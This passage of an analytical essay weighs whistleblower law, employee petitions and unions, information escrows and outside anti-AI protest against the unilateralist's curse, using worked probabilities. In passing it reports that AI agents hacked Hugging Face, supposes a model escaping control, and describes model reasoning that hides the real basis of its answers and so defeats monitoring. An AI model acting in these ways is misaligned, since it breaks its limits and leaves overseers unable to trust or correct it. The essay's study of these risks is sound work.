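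Suppose 1,000 employees each observe a different project, and 50 of the projects are dangerous. Each employee's evidence is a number with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and it averages +1 for dangerous projects and −1 for safe ones. If employees report exactly when the law would protect them, the required strength of evidence has these effects:

| Evidence required | Dangerous projects reported, out of 50 | Safe projects reported by mistake, out of 950 |
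| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0 | 42 | 151 |
| Above 1 | 25 | 22 |
| Above 2 | 8 | 1 |

Lowering the bar from 1 to 0 uncovers 17 more dangers but also produces 129 more mistaken reports, or roughly eight for each extra danger. That is worthwhile if a mistaken report takes up a few days of a well-staffed regulator's time, but not if each report is a front-page story that reveals a trade secret. The law should therefore require less evidence for a confidential report than for a public one. SB 53 already makes a similar distinction. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the company's anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause to go to the attorney general.

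### A researcher and a lawful training run

A researcher in California works on pretraining at a large AI company. The company's next training run breaks no law, but small experiments convince her that it has a 5% chance of producing a model that escapes control and kills many people. Her managers have read her results, held two meetings and added a monitoring tool that she thinks is inadequate.

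Under SB 53 she first has to show that she is a covered employee. Her job is to make models more capable, so the act probably doesn't protect her unless she also has safety duties. A colleague on the safety team with the same evidence would have to show reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger. The act covers loss of control, and the expected deaths are far above its threshold of 50, but it doesn't say whether a 5% chance is "material". He could report to the attorney general and sue if the company dismissed him for it, but he could not rely on SB 53 if he sent the results to a newspaper.

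If Congress passed the federal bill, it would cover her whatever her duties. No federal law forbids the run, so she would have to rely on the bill's provision on danger. She would need a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific, and the company would reply that it had responded appropriately by holding the meetings and adding the tool. If Congress removed the words about an appropriate response, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, the case would depend only on her evidence of danger. She could then report to a regulator or a member of Congress, and seek her job back and double pay if the company punished her.

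The answer under both laws could change if she found that the company had skipped a test it had promised in its safety framework to complete before such a run. A breach of the framework can violate SB 53, so her safety colleague could report it without defending the 5% forecast. She could report it too, under California's general law. But the federal bill covers only breaches of federal law, so under it she would still have to argue about whether the company had responded appropriately.

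## Employee collective action and other ways to pool judgement

A researcher whom whistleblower laws do not protect can still look for colleagues who share her concern. Acting with them makes her harder to punish, because a company that can easily replace one researcher may be unable to replace fifty. Requiring many signatures for a step also partly addresses the unilateralist's curse, because the person whose judgement is most mistaken can no longer take that step alone.

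### Three signatures out of five

In the earlier example, any of five employees could publish a document, and each had a 15.9% chance of mistaking a harmful one for a good one. Suppose they agree to publish only if at least three of them sign. A document worth −1 is then published 3.1% of the time, because at least three people have to make the same mistake. One worth +1 is still published 96.9% of the time.

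| Signatures needed, out of five | A document worth −1 gets out | A document worth +1 gets out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 57.8% | over 99.9% |
| Two | 18.1% | 99.7% |
| Three | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Four | 0.3% | 81.9% |
| Five | under 0.1% | 42.2% |

Requiring three signatures also makes it easier to decide whether to sign. In the version with coloured lights, an employee who saw green and could publish alone had to consider that her choice mattered only if nobody else published. Under the new rule, her signature matters only if exactly two of the other four sign. Counting her own, that would mean three green lights and two red ones, which makes the document 75% likely to be good, so she can follow her own light. The five then decide wrongly about 10% of the time, compared with 25% for a single employee.

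These figures assume that the five make their mistakes independently. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, at least three of them will sign for a harmful document 10.6% of the time. Copying also raises the figure, to 6.8% if one signer always does what another of the five, a respected colleague, does. If two of them copy her, it is 15.9%, because she controls three signatures and so decides the outcome by herself.

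A shared financial interest can do more damage, because extra signatures do not correct an error that everyone makes in the same direction. Suppose all five own shares that would gain from a harmful step, and this raises each person's estimate of the step's value by 1. Each then has an even chance of signing, and the step goes ahead half the time. OpenAI's staff acted collectively in defence of management when they demanded Altman's return in November 2023, and many of them hoped to sell shares. A letter is better evidence of what its signatories believe if it could lower the value of their shares.

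An open letter also has no fixed group of voters. If 26,000 people could sign one and each had a 15.9% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful request, more than 4,000 would sign. A letter with 1,000 names may therefore represent a small and mistaken minority. The percentage who signed, among those who considered the request, is more informative than the number of signatures, but organisers seldom know it.

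### From Project Maven to the Pentagon deals

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published ethical principles for AI (Clubic, *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire*). Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

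The staff's victory only partly lasted. Google removed the promise from its website in February 2025, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and the system has reportedly played a part in targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

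In April 2024 Google employees occupied company offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government and military with cloud computing and AI. Google fired 28 people, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). Campaigners later put the total at about 50 and said that some of those fired had not joined the sit-ins. Google said the protesters had obstructed colleagues' work, and it kept the contract.

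Another dispute began in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was seeking the same permission from Google and OpenAI. Employees of those two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* gave an early count of about 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later reported a total of nearly 1,000. Signatories had to prove they had a company email address.

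The letter accused the Pentagon of making each company fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," it continued, as quoted in The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*. If Google's executives expect OpenAI to accept the terms, refusing would lose Google a customer without preventing anything. Staff at both companies hoped to remove that excuse by showing that neither workforce wanted to accept the terms.

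They did not stop the deals. OpenAI signed one that officially kept its own restrictions on surveillance and weapons. Google let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and more than 600 employees signed a letter opposing this. The agreements reportedly rule out domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But they give the companies no right to veto the government's decisions, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. Alex Turner, who resigned after campaigning against the deal, recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in.

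### The union at Google DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in London concluded that managers could ignore any number of petitions. One employee told The National that two petitions had each gathered hundreds of signatures, and that staff who raised the matter at company meetings got "non-answers". A union would let them negotiate formally, and they could threaten a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini.

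In spring 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionise". That was fair in one respect, since only existing members could vote and the result is little evidence of what other staff thought. The workers wanted Google to end military use of its AI by the United States and Israel, restore the 2018 promise and set up an independent ethics body. They also wanted an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

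DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the British conciliation service, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*. John Chadfield, national officer for technology at one of the unions, later complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that on 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot.

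As of 1 December, the vote was expected soon and would cover 1,200 people, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). If more people vote yes than no, Google will have to negotiate. Its lawyers argue that it would have to negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts it accepts. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits unions' influence to things like working conditions. The workers could therefore win the vote and still have no say over Google's contracts with the Pentagon.

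The right to refuse a project may be easier to negotiate, because an employee's tasks are closer to a working condition than who the customer is. It would also carry little risk from the unilateralist's curse, because an employee who is wrong to refuse withdraws only her own labour, and a project stops only if many people refuse.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest joint statement by AI company staff about safety, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It warned of "a real risk" that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it once companies automated AI research. It also said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The statement asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and institutions that would let the world control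 how fast automated AI research advances, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, shows 1,134 signatories on launch day, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Google said only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely", in a statement quoted in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary).

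That evening, the researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures from each company with the number of employees it had on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced Trask's figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
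| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The list later reached 1,386. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier companies. That would mean a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000, far below Trask's total for three companies. LinkedIn probably overstates staff numbers somewhat, since it showed more people at Anthropic in July than the company counted two months later. But Wang's percentage still looks too high unless she meant a narrower group, such as technical staff.

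Even the lower figure is impressive for a statement by employees about their own industry, but the signatories held different views about slowing or stopping AI development. Among those from OpenAI, Leo Gao wanted companies to coordinate a slowdown, Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban might become urgent, and a colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping. Mowshowitz praised the organisers for finding wording that all the signatories could accept. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the wording as "softpedaling", because a phrase such as "emerging risks" could mean anything from recent hacking incidents to human extinction. The signatories therefore supported having a way to slow down, but their signatures do not show when they would use it.

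Their financial interest is hard to determine. A slowdown might reduce the value of their shares, but critics suspect large AI companies of using safety rules to keep out smaller competitors. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* calls this "a charge, not a proven motive". The letter left the decision to the government, so officials could take either interest into account before acting. Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the letter a week later in a statement calling for mandatory rules (2026).

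John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge". A worry is common knowledge only if the people who share it know that the others share it too, and know that the others know. Jacob Coxon and Bilal Chughtai, who both resigned with public warnings in September, were among the launch-day signatories. The petition may have made it easier for them to speak out, but their resignations don't prove that it did.

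### Concessions and dismissals

Employees have won most when they could credibly threaten to leave, or when management already partly agreed with them. Google depended on scarce AI researchers in 2018, and Maven was a small contract. OpenAI's staff had an offer of jobs at Microsoft in 2023. "Pacing the Frontier" asked almost nothing of the companies, so they could easily endorse it. By contrast, signatories of the letters against the Pentagon deals asked companies to refuse a powerful customer that had just labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

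The clearest cases of employees being dismissed followed office occupations. Press accounts of the letters do not mention anyone losing a job just for signing one. Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier", but OpenAI's chief scientist had too, so she was probably not dismissed for signing it. A DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin says the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its work for Israel, but Google disputes this. There are too few cases to separate the effect of the tactics from the effects of the contract's value, the year and the demand.

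DeepMind's organisers believe their bargaining power may not last. They told Steinhorn, whose article mostly presents their side, that researchers should unionise before companies can claim that AI has made them replaceable too.

### What American labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that it protected seven men who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. A company that dismisses people for protected action may have to reinstate them with back pay, though the case can take years.

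To be legally protected, the action must concern the workers' interests as employees. More than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a programme that collects data on their computer use to train AI models, a campaign described in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026). Monitoring at work is plainly a working condition, but the risk that a future model escapes human control is much harder to describe as one. Appeals to the government can be protected, and in 1978 the Supreme Court protected workers who wanted to distribute a newsletter about the minimum wage and other political questions. But "Pacing the Frontier" doesn't mention pay, jobs or conditions.

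The act does not cover supervisors or independent contractors, so it excludes chief executives and probably many senior researchers who direct other people's work. In 1939 the Supreme Court allowed an employer to dismiss workers who had seized a factory, and in 1953 it allowed another to dismiss technicians who had attacked its product without mentioning their labour dispute. Employees who jointly call their company's model dangerous might lose protection for the same reason as the technicians. The signatories of an AI safety letter are therefore best protected when it also concerns something that affects them at work, such as retaliation against people who report problems.

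### Why people who agree stay silent

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's wishes because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he explained how this can prevent people in a majority from realizing that most others agree with them. Each person sees only what others say in public, concludes that she is in a minority, and stays silent, which misleads everyone else in the same way.

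The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on a single person. His example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to a letter that employees are asked to sign. Suppose 100 employees privately support the letter, and each will sign once a certain number of others have. One person needs no other signatures, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person signs, which is enough for the second, and eventually all 100 have signed. But if the person who needed one signature needs two instead, only the first person signs, although opinion in the company has hardly changed.

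A short list of signatures is thus weak evidence that colleagues disagree. A long list can also mislead, because people may sign without thinking about the request once enough others have signed. "We Will Not Be Divided" grew from about 225 names to nearly 1,000, which could be because people grew braver, copied others or only heard about it later.

A conditional pledge solves the problem of who goes first. Each employee agrees to sign only if a certain number of others do, and the organiser keeps the names secret until that number is reached. In the example where the letter stopped at one name, suppose the organiser promises to publish only with 50 signatures. The 50 boldest employees can all pledge safely, because each needs no more than 49 others. Once their names are published, the remaining employees can sign one by one, as each sees that enough others have signed.

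The condition also protects against the curse, as long as people pledge on their own judgement. The organiser should fix the text and the number in advance, let people withdraw before publication, and confirm that each person works at the company, since a manager could otherwise add false pledges to expose the real ones. Union organisers use something similar. In the United States, the labour board will generally hold an election once 30% of the employees concerned have signed cards, and it does not show the cards to the employer.

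### Reports that stay sealed until they match

Pledges work if somebody has already written a letter. An employee who has seen something alarming may not know whether anyone else has, and asking around could cost her her job. An information escrow holds her report sealed until a set number of other people have filed matching ones. The law professor Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic developed the idea in *Information Escrows* (2012). For an employee who believes that her company skipped a promised safety test, it could work like this:

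1. She writes down what she saw and labels it with the model's internal name and the promise she thinks the company broke.
2. Her own device encrypts the report, so the service can store it with a date but cannot read it.
3. She sets a condition for opening it, such as one other report about the same test.
4. A colleague who knows nothing about her report files his own. Software converts both labels into codes and finds that they match.
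5. The match unlocks the reports for a lawyer, who speaks to each person separately and checks how they know what they claim.
6. If both agree, the lawyer introduces them, and they decide whether to approach the board or a regulator, or to do nothing.

Callisto, an American non-profit, built such a system for survivors of sexual assault at universities. It matches reports that identify the same alleged perpetrator, for example by a phone number or social media account. In a design that its engineers and several cryptographers published in 2018, only a lawyer could decrypt the details, and only after a match. Callisto reported around that time that about 15% of people who used its campus system to look for a match had found one. That figure depends on how many people take part, so it is a poor guide to how often AI employees would match.

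Psst, another non-profit, offers a comparable service to technology workers, who can put information in an encrypted "digital safe" and either ask for help immediately or wait for others with similar concerns. Psst does not appear to have published figures on how many AI employees have used the service or how many have been matched with others.

If any of five employees could act alone, a harmful disclosure would go ahead 57.8% of the time. Requiring two matching reports would reduce that to at most 18.1%, and the real figure should be lower because the lawyer and the two employees can still decide against disclosure. An escrow should also reduce fear, which kept a beneficial document secret 42.2% of the time in the earlier example with five employees. If secrecy made them willing to file whenever their estimate was above 0, two reports would fail to match only 0.3% of the time.

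An escrow can't help someone who is the only person to know a secret. AI concerns are also harder to match than names or phone numbers, since two people may describe the same training run in different words. Two matching reports may come from a single source, as much of the evidence against Altman did. A manager could also file a false report about his own project to find out whether anyone had complained, so the service needs to verify people before telling them about a match. Employees should describe documents instead of uploading them, because SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to a private escrow.

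### Asking an expert without revealing the secret

An employee who notices something worrying at an AI company sometimes needs help judging how serious it is more than she needs an ally. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs a service for this called Third Opinion. The employee submits a question anonymously, leaving out confidential details. AIWI helps her phrase it and find suitable independent experts, then passes on their answers. Unlike evaluators to whom the company has given access, these experts don't need its permission to answer, but they can't inspect its models.

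Suppose she has found that a model's written reasoning leaves out the real basis for many of its answers. Without naming the model or explaining how the company trained it, she could ask how often researchers would expect such omissions in an advanced model, what rate would make monitoring unreliable, and which further test would show whether the problem is serious or harmless. The last question may be the most useful, because she can run the test herself or ask her managers to run it.

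Consulting experts can help substantially even if they know much less than she does. Suppose she consults three, and their errors are independent of hers but twice as large. If she combines the four estimates and gives the experts' less weight, her chance of wrongly publishing the harmful document falls from 15.9% to 9.3%. If all five employees do this with separate experts, the chance that at least one publishes is still 39%. Advice improves each person's judgement but leaves each free to act alone, so it works best combined with a rule requiring several people to agree.

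The experts also depend on her description, so they will share her mistake if she leaves out the tests that a model passed. If they all come from the AI safety movement, they may share her assumptions too, so she should ask for at least one who is sceptical of her fears. Some questions are unsafe to ask because they describe a technique that only one company could have used. Like Psst, AIWI does not appear to publish usage figures for its service. Its users are anonymous for their safety, so it is hard to find out whether they went on to act more wisely.

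## Direct action by outside activists

Unlike employees, activists outside the companies have little inside knowledge to pool before they act, but they share a cause and, in the public's eyes, a reputation. A few people who chain an office door, or one person who attacks an executive, can affect the reputation of thousands of campaigners who had no say in the decision.

Direct action obstructs or confronts its target. Much of it is legal, such as a hunger strike on a public pavement. Civil disobedience breaks the law openly and without violence, with the aim of changing a law or policy. Violence injures or threatens people.

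| Form | How many people it takes | Effect on others who share the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March or rally | Many, if it is to have much influence | Small, since a poor turnout is soon forgotten |
| Hunger strike | One | Modest, since the striker bears most of the harm |
| Blockade | A handful | Considerable, through news coverage and prosecutions |
| Attack | One | Potentially severe, even if the attacker belongs to no group |

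### The groups and their rules

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to seek a halt to the most dangerous AI development, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). The group protests, petitions and lobbies within the law. Its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose open letter calling for a pause inspired PauseAI's name. Holly Elmore runs a separate American organisation, PauseAI US, which vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message.

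Two former PauseAI participants, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law without violence. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the two men started Stop AI, which demands a permanent worldwide ban and has blockaded company offices. Elmore could only stop them from acting in PauseAI's name. That doesn't limit the damage unless the public can tell the two groups apart, which is difficult when their names are so similar.

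Newer groups have mostly kept to marches. Michaël Trazzi founded Stop The AI Race, which held its first demonstration in March 2026. Another group, Ban RSI, wants a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Sydney Von Arx, the safety researcher who had criticised OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators, represented the group at a November protest, so at least some outside activists are well informed.

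### The blockade of OpenAI and the trial

On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI chained the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could carry on protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). Officers cited the protesters and cut the chain.

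Police had arrested several Stop AI members since 2024, but Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first to stand trial in the city. She faced four misdemeanour charges: trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that her lawyer planned a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent something worse. In California the defendant has to show that:

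1. she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm;
2. she had no adequate legal alternative;
3. she did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid;
4. she believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed it too;
5. she had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

Stuart Russell, an AI scientist who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, testified for her. In June 2026 the jury rejected the defence and convicted her on all four counts. Jurors do not give reasons, so little can be inferred from the verdict about what they thought of the danger from AI. They could have believed Russell and still decided that protesting on the pavement was an adequate alternative, or that blocking one door for a morning would not prevent a catastrophe.

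Kaufmyn's lawyer said free-speech concerns later led the judge to dismiss the charge of interfering with a business, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her term on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

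The punishment attracted more attention than the protest had. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to answer Stop AI's invitation to a press conference when the trial began, but newspapers in Britain and India covered Kaufmyn's surrender. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports non-violent direct action, as saying she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Kaufmyn was already shifting her attention from company executives to the city's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

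### Hunger strikes and marches

Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in September 2025. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the risk of human extinction and call for an end to the technology's development. He stopped after 30 days without a reply. By then, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

Trazzi and another activist, Denys Sheremet, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office that same month. Their request was much smaller than Reichstadter's: they asked the company to say that it would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, and Sheremet continued longer. DeepMind did not make the promise. A year later both Amodei and Demis Hassabis spoke in favour of a slower pace, but there is no evidence that the hunger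 strikes influenced them.

The marches of 2026 drew larger crowds, though still small ones:

- In February more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. Hundreds marched in London again in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.
- On 17 September about two dozen people rallied outside a technology conference in San Francisco, as Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. Dozens joined a march that month from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall, where they asked the mayor to declare a local AI emergency (Mediafax, *„Extincția este pe masă”*).
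- In October activists held a nationwide protest to demand a freeze on rapid AI development and action from Congress, which KQED covered in *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).
- On 14 November about 150 people in San Francisco and 100 in Paris called for a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence. Stop The AI Race organised rallies in some twenty cities that day, according to TVN's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*.
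- On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, about 30 people protested outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York and roughly three times as many outside the company's headquarters. Police made several arrests in New York, according to Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026).

More people working at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" than attended any one of the San Francisco protests. Small crowds also make it easier for a few participants to define the cause. Some of the New York protesters carried banners against immigration enforcement and war, messages that many supporters of a pause might not have chosen.

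### Threats and attacks

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to stay inside after callers warned police that Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to kill people at the company's offices. Days earlier he had allegedly assaulted another leader of the group during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. Stop AI said it had expelled him and alerted the police. He then disappeared, and members of the group said in 2026 that they had not seen him since.

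On 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he threatened to burn down the building. He had written about AI causing human extinction. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson and also faces federal charges, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. In July, a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

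Two days after the attack, police arrested two people over a gunshot near the house. In *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) counted the gunshot as a second attack on Altman, but Fortune (2026) reported the same day that it was unclear whether anyone had targeted him.

The protest groups condemned the April attack at once. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public chat server in about two years. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one that was ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended none of its events. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. The group called the attack "wholly inconsistent with our values" in a statement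 quoted by Common Dreams.

Commentators still blamed the movement. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI fears, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want to regulate technology with those that want to destroy it. Weiss-Blatt's argument also applies to AI executives, who have issued similar warnings, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. Kaufmyn justified her blockade with Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us".

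PauseAI replied that without organised, peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. Both sides could be partly right. Nobody has measured whether belonging to a disciplined group lowers the risk of violence or whether alarming rhetoric raises it, but a hypothetical example shows how much the answer could matter. Suppose 20,000 people are seriously frightened of AI, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking someone in the next ten years. The chance of at least one attack is then 86%. It would fall to 63% if group membership halved each person's risk, and rise to 98% if alarming rhetoric doubled that risk.

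### How well the curse fits

The forum commenter who answered Alistair's call for direct action feared that a small minority would blockade an office against most campaigners' judgement. Suppose ten groups could each stage a blockade, and that it would do the cause more harm than good, with a value of −1. If the groups' errors in estimating that value are as large as the employees' in the earlier examples, there is an 82% chance that at least one group will go ahead. If their errors are twice as large because outsiders know less, the chance rises to over 97%.

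But outsiders don't always need the inside knowledge they lack. An activist who wants to stop a particular launch has to guess what the company's tests found, and may choose the wrong model or week. A campaign to ban superintelligence, however, relies mainly on public arguments, which an employee can't settle with a confidential document either. An experienced campaigner may also judge better than an engineer whether a blockade will win or lose public support.

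The theory also fits Kaufmyn much better than it fits an attacker. It assumes that well-meaning people make honest errors, which describes a group planning a sit-in but not someone in acute psychosis, whom a norm of deference would be unlikely to restrain. An extreme act still becomes more likely as the number of people grows, but the remedy has to be moderation, medical care and policing.

Activists can answer that they have nobody inside the company to report to. An employee can go to her manager or the board, while Reichstadter spent 30 days at the door without getting a meeting. AI companies did not ask the public before exposing it to the risks their own leaders describe. Krueger said at Stop AI's press conference that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads".

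This is a good reason for activists not to defer to the companies, but a much weaker reason to ignore other campaigners, who did not build the models and will share the blame if a protest goes wrong. Outsiders can also use elections, courts and legislatures, though these may be slow. Before deciding for itself whether to hold a blockade, Stop AI could have asked PauseAI and the safety researchers it admires how one would affect their work, though Elmore had in effect already given PauseAI's answer.

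### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It may make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look dangerous.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found the first effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group alongside a description of another group whose tactics or aims varied. When the other group used radical tactics, participants saw the moderates as less radical and supported them more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

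A study of real protests had similar results. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The researchers had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, so something else that month may have contributed.

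Neither result means that disruption helps the group that carries it out. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people supported movements less when the movements used more extreme tactics, largely because people found it harder to identify with such movements. A blockade might therefore reduce support for Stop AI and increase support for PauseAI.

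Historical evidence on violence is less favourable. Omar Wasow estimated that non-violent Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. He used rainfall to isolate the effect of violent protests in 1968, because rain keeps people indoors but has no obvious influence on their politics. He found that the violence probably moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 mainly non-violent campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006. They found that armed groups active at the same time did not improve a campaign's chances, and seemed to reduce them indirectly because fewer people took part.

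These findings may not transfer to AI. Moderates benefit only if the public sees two distinct groups, and most British people already knew the difference between a long-established environmental charity and activists who blocked motorways. Someone who first hears about Stop AI, PauseAI and Stop The AI Race after a firebombing may see only one movement. Elmore expects this to change as the subject becomes more familiar. Until then, one extreme act could do more harm to the small AI movement than to the climate movement.

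PauseAI claims that most people already want a pause. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults in 2023 and estimated that 51% would support a pause on some kinds of AI development and 25% would oppose it. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the result, 64% said superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. Pollsters have asked much less about protest, and people who want a pause may still dislike a blockade. Activists have more to gain from recruiting the many people who are already sympathetic than from shocking them.

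### Civil disobedience and anonymous sabotage

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defined civil disobedience as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or government policy. People who practise it give fair notice, act in the open and accept the legal consequences. In doing so they show that they respect the law in general, even as they break part of it. Rawls thought it justified in a nearly just society if three conditions hold:

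1. The injustice is substantial and clear.
2. Ordinary appeals to the majority have failed.
3. Groups with equally good reasons to disobey coordinate, so that together they do not do more damage than any of them intends.

Kaufmyn's blockade fits Rawls's definition of civil disobedience fairly well. She acted openly and without violence, argued her case in court and served her sentence. She did not object to the trespass law itself, but Rawls allows people to break one law to protest against a different policy. His conditions for justification are harder for her to meet. He had in mind clear violations of basic rights, such as denying a minority the vote, whereas she was acting on a disputed forecast of catastrophe. He also expected people to try appealing to the majority first, and campaigners had done so for only a few years.

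With his third condition, Rawls anticipated the unilateralist's curse by four decades. He saw that several groups could each be justified in dissenting but together dissent too much, and he suggested an alliance to regulate the overall level of dissent. Stop AI had no such alliance with the groups whose reputation it shared.

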